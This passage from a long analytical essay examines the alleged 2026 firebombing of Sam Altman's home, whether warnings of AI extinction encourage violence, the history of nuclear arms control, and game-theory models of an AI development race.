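Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that state prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. They also charged him with attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. The state charges carry 19 years to life.

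Some coverage made the government's position on terrorism sound firmer than it was. Newsmax quoted US attorney Craig Missakian as saying that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. In his full statement, published in the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he said it would do so if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

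Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger from AI, and she blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

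In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the firebombing suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a plot, but if someone did help him, it would be wrong to treat him as an isolated individual.

At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet decided whether the defendant carried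 out the attack or what his state of mind was.

#### The link to PauseAI

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. The group says he held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

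Several months before the attack, he had also visited Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Members told him it would, and he stopped posting there, according to the group's statements to Fortune and on social media.

Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This fits the earlier comparison with the climate movement, in which few activists are isolated or violent. But the suspect had found both groups, and neither kept him involved. Stop AI's firm answer protected its forum but also ended the group's contact with someone who was thinking about violence.

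### A shooting with a different target

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre in his district. A note against data centres was left at his door. People oppose data centres because of electricity prices, water use, noise or the loss of land, and nothing publicly known links this shooting to fear of extinction.

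Researchers can reasonably count both attacks as violence against the AI industry and its supporters. But those studying whether extinction warnings cause violence have to exclude the Indianapolis shooting, or at least classify its motive as unknown, because including it would double the number of attacks without adding any evidence about the warnings.

### The dispute over the cause

#### Extinction rhetoric

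After the attack on Altman's home, some prominent people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made this argument in more detail to Goldman. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious people who are looking for a purpose. She considers the lockdown of OpenAI's offices in November 2025 a missed warning.

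The claim that rhetoric caused the attack can mean that, without warnings about AI, the suspect would not have targeted Altman, or that he would never have become violent at all. The document, if authentic, supports the first reading fairly well. The evidence for the second is much weaker, particularly if he was psychotic, because he might then have fixed on some other danger.

Mental illness doesn't rule out an ideological motive, however. In a 2015 comparison, Emily Corner and Paul Gill found signs of mental illness in about a third of lone-actor terrorists but only around 3% of those who belonged to groups. A person in crisis may still draw on the ideas around him to decide who his enemies are, so both the defence and the critics of rhetoric could be partly right.

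If warning about the danger of AI makes a speaker responsible for violence, the AI companies' own leaders share that responsibility with the protesters. Altman was one of the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. After the attack, he suggested that a critical magazine profile of him might have played a part, but he also wrote that fear of AI "is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

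#### Economic and political grievance

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, thinks that violence connected with AI has much broader causes. He builds on the work of Mauro Lubrano, who studies violent opposition to technology, and divides the grievances that AI creates into three domains:

| Domain | Examples of the grievance |
|---|---|
| The economic order | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and communities that bear the environmental costs of data centres without having agreed to them |
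| State and institutional power | Surveillance, military use of AI, weak regulation, and a danger to civilisation that institutions seem unable to handle |
| Social and personal life | Loss of community and identity, or direct harm from an AI system to a person or someone close to them |

He connects these domains through what he calls an accountability gap. When an algorithm denies someone a welfare payment, there may be no official who made the decision, and the engineers who designed the system have never heard of that person. People who have been harmed but can't find anyone responsible may direct their anger at a visible target, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a data centre. On this account, grievances are most likely to lead to violence when people also think they have no lawful way to get redress.

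This framework explains the Indianapolis shooting better than extinction rhetoric does, and it can also account for older attacks. Theodore Kaczynski killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he opposed industrial society, long before anyone published a survey of extinction estimates. But the two explanations overlap, since fear of extinction is one of the grievances in the framework's second domain.

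The accountability gap is harder to apply to extinction risk, because people who warn about it usually say clearly that a few companies and their leaders are responsible. Veilleux-Lepage could reply that the suspect chose Altman because he was the most visible of them. But then an attack on a named culprit would fit the framework whether responsibility was obvious or obscure. He presents the framework as a theory and does not claim to have tested it. One test would be whether attacks increase after layoffs and data-centre approvals or after prominent warnings of extinction.

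#### The advocates' reply

Safety advocates deny that their warnings are to blame. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, condemned the attack on the day it happened in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Others say there is a double standard, because most people don't hold all of a politician's critics responsible when a lone attacker kills that politician. They also say that a warning is not incitement, and that people who believe a danger is real have a duty to report it.

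The duty to warn is a strong reply if the warning is accurate and careful, but it doesn't excuse every way of phrasing one. A speaker can give a 10% estimate, explain the uncertainty and describe lawful things to do. Another could give the same estimate but tell an anxious audience that certain named people are about to murder their children, leaving out most of what might discourage an attacker. Lubrano, who spoke to Goldman, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

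### What a handful of cases can show

The two episodes show that a person who fears extinction from AI can come to consider violence and, if the charges are true, attempt it, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether the fear makes violence more likely.

In the YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% of American adults said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. That share is equivalent to roughly 140 million people. Most of them probably don't think about it much, but even if only 1% hold the belief firmly, one alleged attacker would be one in 1.4 million firm believers.

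The rate of attacks is also uncertain. One attack occurred in roughly the three years after the 2023 statement on extinction. If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, that record is statistically compatible with anything from one attack every 120 years to almost two a year. Neither a second attack next month nor a year without one would prove that the rate had changed. The rate could change, however, because more people may come to believe that extinction is close.

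To test whether warnings cause violence, researchers would need to compare people who heard them with similar people who did not. Nobody has done this, and because attacks are so rare, a study would need an enormous sample. Researchers could more easily study support for violence, for instance by randomly assigning people to read an extinction estimate with or without a description of lawful action. Such a study would not show who would go on to commit violence.

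A low rate of violence does not reassure the people on the suspect's list. One successful attack could kill several of them, and its political effects could last for years. Precautions against a rare danger are reasonable, and taking them does not require concluding that people who share the attacker's fear are dangerous.

### Remedies and the cost to lawful protest

Protest groups can make their own rules stricter. Volunteers for PauseAI US sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers reject signs with words or images that might suggest violence, such as blood. After Kirchner's disappearance, Hall wanted Stop AI to use a more hopeful message and considered organising a general strike. This fits the research on fear appeals, which found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what they could do.

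Bans are harder to judge because a forum that tolerates talk of violence may spread it, but a person who is banned may be left with only people who agree with him, or with nobody. Groups could reduce this problem by having someone speak privately to a member who brings up violence, and by contacting the police about credible threats, as Stop AI did.

Some critics want those who issue warnings to take responsibility for how people act on them. Those who issue warnings can easily choose their words with care, but a law holding them responsible would fail in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and publishing a probability of extinction falls far short of that standard.

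Governments could instead watch the movement more closely, but attackers are so rare that this would mostly affect innocent people. If a million people feared extinction from AI and ten of them were planning violence, a screening method that was right 99% of the time would probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 people who were planning nothing. About one in 1,000 of those flagged would be dangerous, and real screening methods are far less accurate than this.

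Lawful protesters may then stay away. Sizemore told Goldman that after the attack some Stop AI members were already anxious about being associated with it, though they had done nothing wrong. If peaceful groups do keep frightened people from acting alone, scaring off their members could make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage expects violence to become more likely too if governments treat opposition to AI as a security threat, since this would confirm the suspicion that lawful channels are closed. He considers many of the grievances legitimate and would rather governments address them through regulation.

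Protecting the likely victims is less controversial. Companies can guard their staff, and police can investigate specific threats, without judging anyone's opinion about extinction. Earlier psychiatric treatment might also help in cases like the one Ward describes, whatever the patient fears. But heavier security has a drawback, because staff who rarely meet their critics may find it easier to think of them all as dangerous.

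## Survival of humanity or survival of the nation: the lesson of nuclear weapons

A government that takes a warning of catastrophe seriously can do far more than a lone attacker or a protest group. It can negotiate a treaty or try to build more weapons than its rival. Scientists and campaigners have twice tried to turn fear of nuclear war into an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first attempt failed in 1946. The second, in the 1980s, was followed by an agreement, though it is less certain that fear produced it.

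### Whose survival is at stake

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the so-called Copenhagen School, set out the theory in a 1998 book. They describe securitisation as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*).

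A speaker first names something that must survive, which the theory calls the referent object. The speaker then names a threat to it and proposes a measure that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or mass surveillance. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it, so people can treat an imaginary danger as an emergency and ignore a real one. An introduction from E-International Relations compares the move to making a promise or a bet, where saying the words is itself an action.

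In macrosecuritisation, the group that must survive is all of humanity. Buzan and Wæver added this idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) because the original securitisation theory had mostly dealt with states and similar groups. Such groups can easily portray each other as threats, whereas a speaker who says that all of humanity is in danger has trouble finding an audience and has no office like a president's from which to ask for sacrifices.

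Suppose an adviser tells a president in 1946 that atomic war could destroy civilisation. If the president thinks humanity's survival is at stake, the danger is the bomb itself, whoever owns it, and joint control makes sense even if his country loses some power. If he thinks the nation's survival is at stake, the danger is another country's bomb, which gives him a reason to build more of his own. He can accept the same estimate of the destruction in both cases, and a more alarming estimate would strengthen either response. Officials who hear warnings about AI face the same choice between seeing a threat to humanity and seeing a threat to their nation.

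### Why great powers tend to put the nation first

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, tried to explain why states repeatedly fail to act against threats to humanity. According to the summary of his dissertation in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They can agree when they see humanity's survival as the issue. When each puts its own survival first, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thinks three things influence which view wins:

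- how stable the balance of power is
- what domestic groups want and how much influence they have over their audiences
- what political leaders believe about the threat

This is plausible but hard to test. Leaders' beliefs are so closely tied to the decisions they explain that almost any outcome could fit the theory afterwards. Scholars also disagree about which outcomes count as successes. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, notes that Sears counted biological weapons and nuclear winter among the issues on which the great powers had agreed that humanity was in danger. Belfield questions the biological weapons example because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

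*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears to explain why governments adopted the bomb and still have it. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. The first is a timing problem called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments could most easily have given up the bomb when it was new, but they did not agree then on how dangerous it was. By the time most people recognised the danger, military plans and alliances depended on nuclear weapons. Rabitz describes a similar trap for new technologies in general, in which uncertainty prevents strong agreements early on and the technology is too entrenched for them later.

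The second reason is that nuclear deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but the worst possible war far more destructive. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term but about 63% over a century. Each government can reasonably expect to leave office before a nuclear war happens, and much of the expected harm falls on foreigners and people not yet born.

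Few voters seem to make this calculation deliberately. The summary cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizeable chance that nuclear war would kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and his colleagues found that Americans saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. This matches the research on fear appeals, in which frightened people who felt helpless were less likely to act.

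Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that the system of sovereign states assumes an indefinite future, so officials come to treat nuclear weapons as something humanity can live with forever. They say that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has succeeded, which conflicts with Sears's list. Part of the disagreement may be over what success means. Governments have several times agreed to limit nuclear weapons, but never to put humanity's survival above their own security.

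### Could protecting humanity enlarge state power?

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warned that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make those threats worse. He proposed a framework in which security policy protects humanity, through means that include mutual restraint and resilience.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also titled *Existential security*, argue that this could give states more power. Governments that are already strong will probably decide what counts as humanity's interest, and a dominant state could then present its own interests as everyone's. Governments have used the language of humanity and civilisation to justify violence before.

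Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that could lead to harm later. A threat can pass, but conditions that might one day lead to catastrophe will always exist, so emergency measures against them might never end. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to global surveillance.

They raise this as a danger but accept that collective emergency measures may be necessary. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often such measures go too far. A government that rejects a shared framework may keep just as much emergency power in the name of national security. Their objection is most useful for asking who would hold the new powers under a particular proposal, and whether the strongest state would also be subject to them.

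### The atomic scientists' campaign

Some scientists worried about an arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, urging both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists could campaign openly.

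Scientists who had worked on the bomb deliberately tried to frighten the public. In a January 1946 Collier's article titled "I'm a Frightened Man", Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told readers he was writing to frighten them. In the book *One World or None*, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described a similar bomb exploding over New York. The scientists also founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and what became the Federation of American Scientists, and lobbied Congress.

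The scientists were making a forecast, since the United States still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, too few to end civilisation. But unlike people who warn about extinction from AI, they could point to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Their campaign helped make a radical proposal respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the proposal's support partly to fear of atomic war and to the scientists' new prestige. They also cite the recent world war, which made ordinary politics look like a failure, and the creation of the United Nations, which made new international bodies seem possible. A warning as frightening as Urey's might have achieved much less in a calmer decade.

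Fear did not make most Americans want to share the bomb. In a Gallup poll taken weeks after Hiroshima, about seven in ten wanted the United States to keep the secret to itself. In the summer of 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control, as the scientists had asked, but also banned sharing most atomic information, even with Britain.

#### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

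In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which the committee completed in March.

The report argued that inspections alone would not be enough, because if every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out which ones were secretly making bombs. It therefore proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could seize them all if the agreement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended more on American–Soviet cooperation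 and openness than on immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch opened on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He spoke of humanity's survival, but he had changed the report in ways that protected the United States. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with a plan that suited his own country.

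| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous facilities | A UN authority owns and runs them, including all uranium mines | The authority runs the most dangerous ones, and private firms can mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages, after the authority exists | Given up only at a late stage | Destroyed within three months |
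| Violations | Openness gives other countries warning | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secrets while the Americans still had their bombs and could back out. Gromyko's plan would have ended the American monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

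In December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but abstentions by the Soviet Union and Poland effectively ended it. Talks continued until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

#### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were several causes and removing one would probably not have changed the result.

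Distrust was growing quickly. In the few weeks before the committee finished its report, Canada revealed a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, American officials had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was also negotiating for propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme.

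The difficulty of verification made this distrust harder to overcome. Neither side had satellites, and Stalin's government treated foreign inspectors as spies. Even a little cheating would have mattered, because a country that had hidden five atomic weapons would have had a monopoly if no other country had any.

Soviet aims were probably the most important obstacle. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and reportedly told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* says that Stalin seems never to have considered the bomb a threat to humanity that required extraordinary measures, and that Truman was only half persuaded. If so, a fairer American plan would probably have failed too. This is not certain, because historians know less about Soviet decisions than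 about American ones.

Fear had mixed effects. The historian Paul Boyer argued that the scientists' campaign prepared the public for a policy the scientists opposed, because people who feared the bomb and distrusted Moscow could easily conclude that America needed a bigger arsenal. He may be right about public opinion, but the campaign can hardly have started the arms race, since Stalin was reacting to the bomb itself rather than to articles in Collier's.

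James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, changed his mind for other reasons. He had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more cooperative, and he accepted the idea of international control in late 1945 after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

The Baruch Plan also gives Hobson and Corry's objection some support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The people who wrote the original report seem to have sincerely wanted to protect humanity, but their plan became much more favourable to the United States once the US government adopted it.

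### Nuclear winter and the protests of the 1980s

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in Science that smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. In an accompanying paper, biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

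Strategists had mostly treated nuclear war as a danger that each side posed to the other, and a country that destroyed all of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack might have hoped to survive. If Sagan and his colleagues were right about this "nuclear winter", the attacker's own people could freeze and starve even if the victim never fired back. A leader who cared only about his own country would then have the same reason to avoid a nuclear war as one who cared about all of humanity.

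Officials could still use the possibility of a nuclear winter to justify new weapons. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that it strengthened the case for deterrence and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. The science was also uncertain. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, calculated a much milder cooling. Later models have again projected severe effects, including famines that could kill billions.

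Public alarm had begun earlier. NATO decided in 1979 to put new US missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in October 1983 more than two million marched in Western Europe. The US House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. NATO began installing the missiles that November anyway, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

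Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In Geneva that November, he and Reagan declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. In Reykjavik a year later, they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Reagan would not accept limits on testing his missile shield. In December 1987, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Their negotiators also did much of the work on START, a 1991 treaty that limited each side's long-range weapons.

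#### Did alarm move the leaders?

Reagan and Gorbachev both said that fear of nuclear war affected them. Reagan wrote in his diary in October 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". In a 1985 interview, he compared nuclear winter to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" for him to act.

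Reagan's diary is better evidence than Gorbachev's recollection, because Reagan wrote it at the time, while Gorbachev was looking back many years later and had a reputation as a peacemaker to protect. Neither statement shows what the leaders would have done otherwise, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before the film.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. In April 1982, as the freeze movement was growing fast, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. His tone towards Moscow softened in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. That counts against Gorbachev as the sole cause of the change, but it fits several other explanations. Reagan was facing an election, his military build-up was well under way, and he had recently learned that Soviet officials might really fear an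 American attack. By the time he signed the INF Treaty, the protests had shrunk and estimates of nuclear winter had become less frightening.

The terms of the agreements cast more doubt on the idea that fear of nuclear winter helped cause them. Sagan had suggested that using between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to risk a nuclear winter. The INF Treaty covered about 4% of the two countries' arsenals and let them keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. START allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Leaders who were mainly trying to prevent a nuclear winter would have needed much deeper cuts.

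Ordinary national fear explains the INF Treaty better than fear for humanity does. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet missiles could reach Western Europe as quickly. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the military. The Reykjavik talks are harder to explain this way, because Reagan and Gorbachev both considered giving up far more than their advisers thought wise.

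Alarm may have worked indirectly. The marches made it harder for Western governments to refuse negotiations. Scientists gave Gorbachev arguments he could use against his own generals. They also helped show that inspections were possible. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, where they could help monitor a ban on testing. But alarm also helped Reagan promote his missile shield, which then prevented a larger agreement in Reykjavik.

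### What changed between 1946 and 1987

In both periods, fear helped bring ambitious proposals to leaders and also helped justify weapons. The situations differed in other ways that probably mattered more.

| | 1946 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A few American bombs and no Soviet ones | More than 20,000 on each side |
| What the agreement covered | A whole technology | One class of missiles |
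| Cost of undetected cheating | Could give the cheater a monopoly | Small, because both sides kept thousands of other weapons |
| Ways to check | No satellites, and a closed Soviet Union | Satellites and inspections on each other's territory |
| Existing channels | A UN commission a few months old | About 25 years of agreements and talks |
| Leaders | Truman half persuaded, Stalin not interested | Both wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons |

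These differences fit Sears's theory fairly well, since the balance of power was more stable in 1987 and the leaders saw the threat more similarly. They also fit a simpler explanation, that states cooperate when an agreement serves their national interests and they can check that the other side is complying. Lewis-Jones (2025) comes close to combining the two explanations in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, arguing that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security.

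According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping more countries from getting the bomb. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who hopes to stop a dangerous technology early, because the rivals cooperated only after both had built it.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to the 1987 treaty without trusting each other first. Reagan liked to repeat the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the treaty let each side post inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Trust probably grew partly because the inspections worked. The two governments could also build on earlier steps, including a hotline between their capitals and the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the first limits on their long-range missiles. ControlAI's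 *Cold War to Code War* argues that the SALT agreements prepared the way for deeper cuts later. ControlAI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but the sequence of treaties supports it.

This also fits Ilan Kelman's finding that disasters rarely start diplomacy from nothing. In 1946 the alarm came before the two governments had any practical way to limit atomic weapons together. By the 1980s they had negotiators, satellites and draft proposals that leaders could use if they wanted an agreement.

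The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and *Framing the Bomb* describes a wider breakdown of nuclear arms control since then. The United States and Russia had accused each other of cheating, and the United States also wanted to be free to match China, which the treaty did not cover. Their arsenals could still kill most of the people in both countries, but that danger did not keep the two governments in the treaty.

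## Whether AI extinction warnings have produced a race or restraint

American and Soviet leaders agreed to destroy nuclear weapons only after both countries had built thousands of them. Companies and governments are still deciding whether to build the AI systems that some of them fear. A warning of extinction could make them more careful, or it could convince them that they must build these systems before a careless rival does.

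### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each race towards advanced AI or hold back. Winning is worth 1. If anyone races, there is a probability r of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If only one races, it expects 1 − r and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects (1 − r)/2. If both hold back, they share the benefits safely and get 0.5 each.

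| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

At a 20% risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. A developer who races gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 if the rival holds back, and 0.4 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.4 each, although they would get 0.5 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they would still face it at a 10% risk, the median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey.

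When r is above 50%, racing alone has an expected payoff below 0.5, so each developer prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, which makes this an assurance game. But both racing remains an equilibrium for any risk below 100%, because even a tiny chance of winning is better than none. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back is above (1 − r)/r. This is the same threshold as in the collective-risk dilemma, and it equals 67% at a 60% risk.

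If one developer believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 60%, the first races whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it expects a payoff of 0 from holding back and 0.2 from racing, so it races too, even though it thinks the race will probably end in disaster. It would still race if its estimate rose to 90%, because its expected payoff from racing would be 0.05, which is more than 0. A campaign that only made worried people more worried would therefore have no effect here. To have an effect, it would have to persuade the sceptic that the risk is above 50%, or change the payoffs from racing.

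These results depend on treating defeat as equal to extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that officials might think this way, as did people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. But if losing safely is worth half as much as winning, and a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 50%, then holding back while the other races has an expected value of 0.4, compared with 0.375 for joining in. A developer that could accept its rival's victory might therefore let the rival go ahead.

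### When developers choose how careful to be

The two-player game treats the danger as fixed, but developers can choose how much care to take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

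In the simplest case, two teams know each other's ability. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its safety below s − Δ. Staying behind gives the follower (1 − e)s, which is at least as good as overtaking if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 40%, and when enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or, more surprisingly, when there is better information about how capable each team is.

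In this model, the teams already know exactly how much risk they are taking and take it anyway, so telling them that AI is dangerous would not help. A warning that AI would be dangerous in a rival's hands could do harm, because it raises enmity between the teams.

### Founders who feared AI and built it

Several of the leading AI companies exist partly because their founders were afraid of AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing it, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with others that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, had probably done more than anyone to speed up the technology. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind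 get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The same reasoning then led people to start competitors to OpenAI. Former employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and also incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

These founders usually reasoned that someone would build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be someone careful. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that people who warn of extinction, people who want to speed AI up and people who focus on its present harms all tend to treat its course as inevitable, which narrows the policies they consider. The paper's evidence is one manifesto from each camp. The argument fits the founders better than it fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,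 which wants governments to halt the technology and whose manifesto represents the extinction camp.

Anthropic also tried holding back. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but delayed releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway.

Founders' statements about their motives are weak evidence, because wanting to protect humanity sounds better than wanting to be rich and famous, and a founder can want both. It is also hard to know how much difference the founders made, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and had the money and researchers to continue without these rivals. Still, Altman wrote his email before OpenAI existed and did not write it for the public, so it is fairly good evidence that fear of AI influenced who entered the race and how early. There is much less evidence on how much that fear sped up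 AI overall, and some of the people it drew in have since used their position to call for a slowdown.

### AI as a contest for national survival

Companies compete for customers and investors, and governments increasingly describe AI as a contest their country must not lose. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

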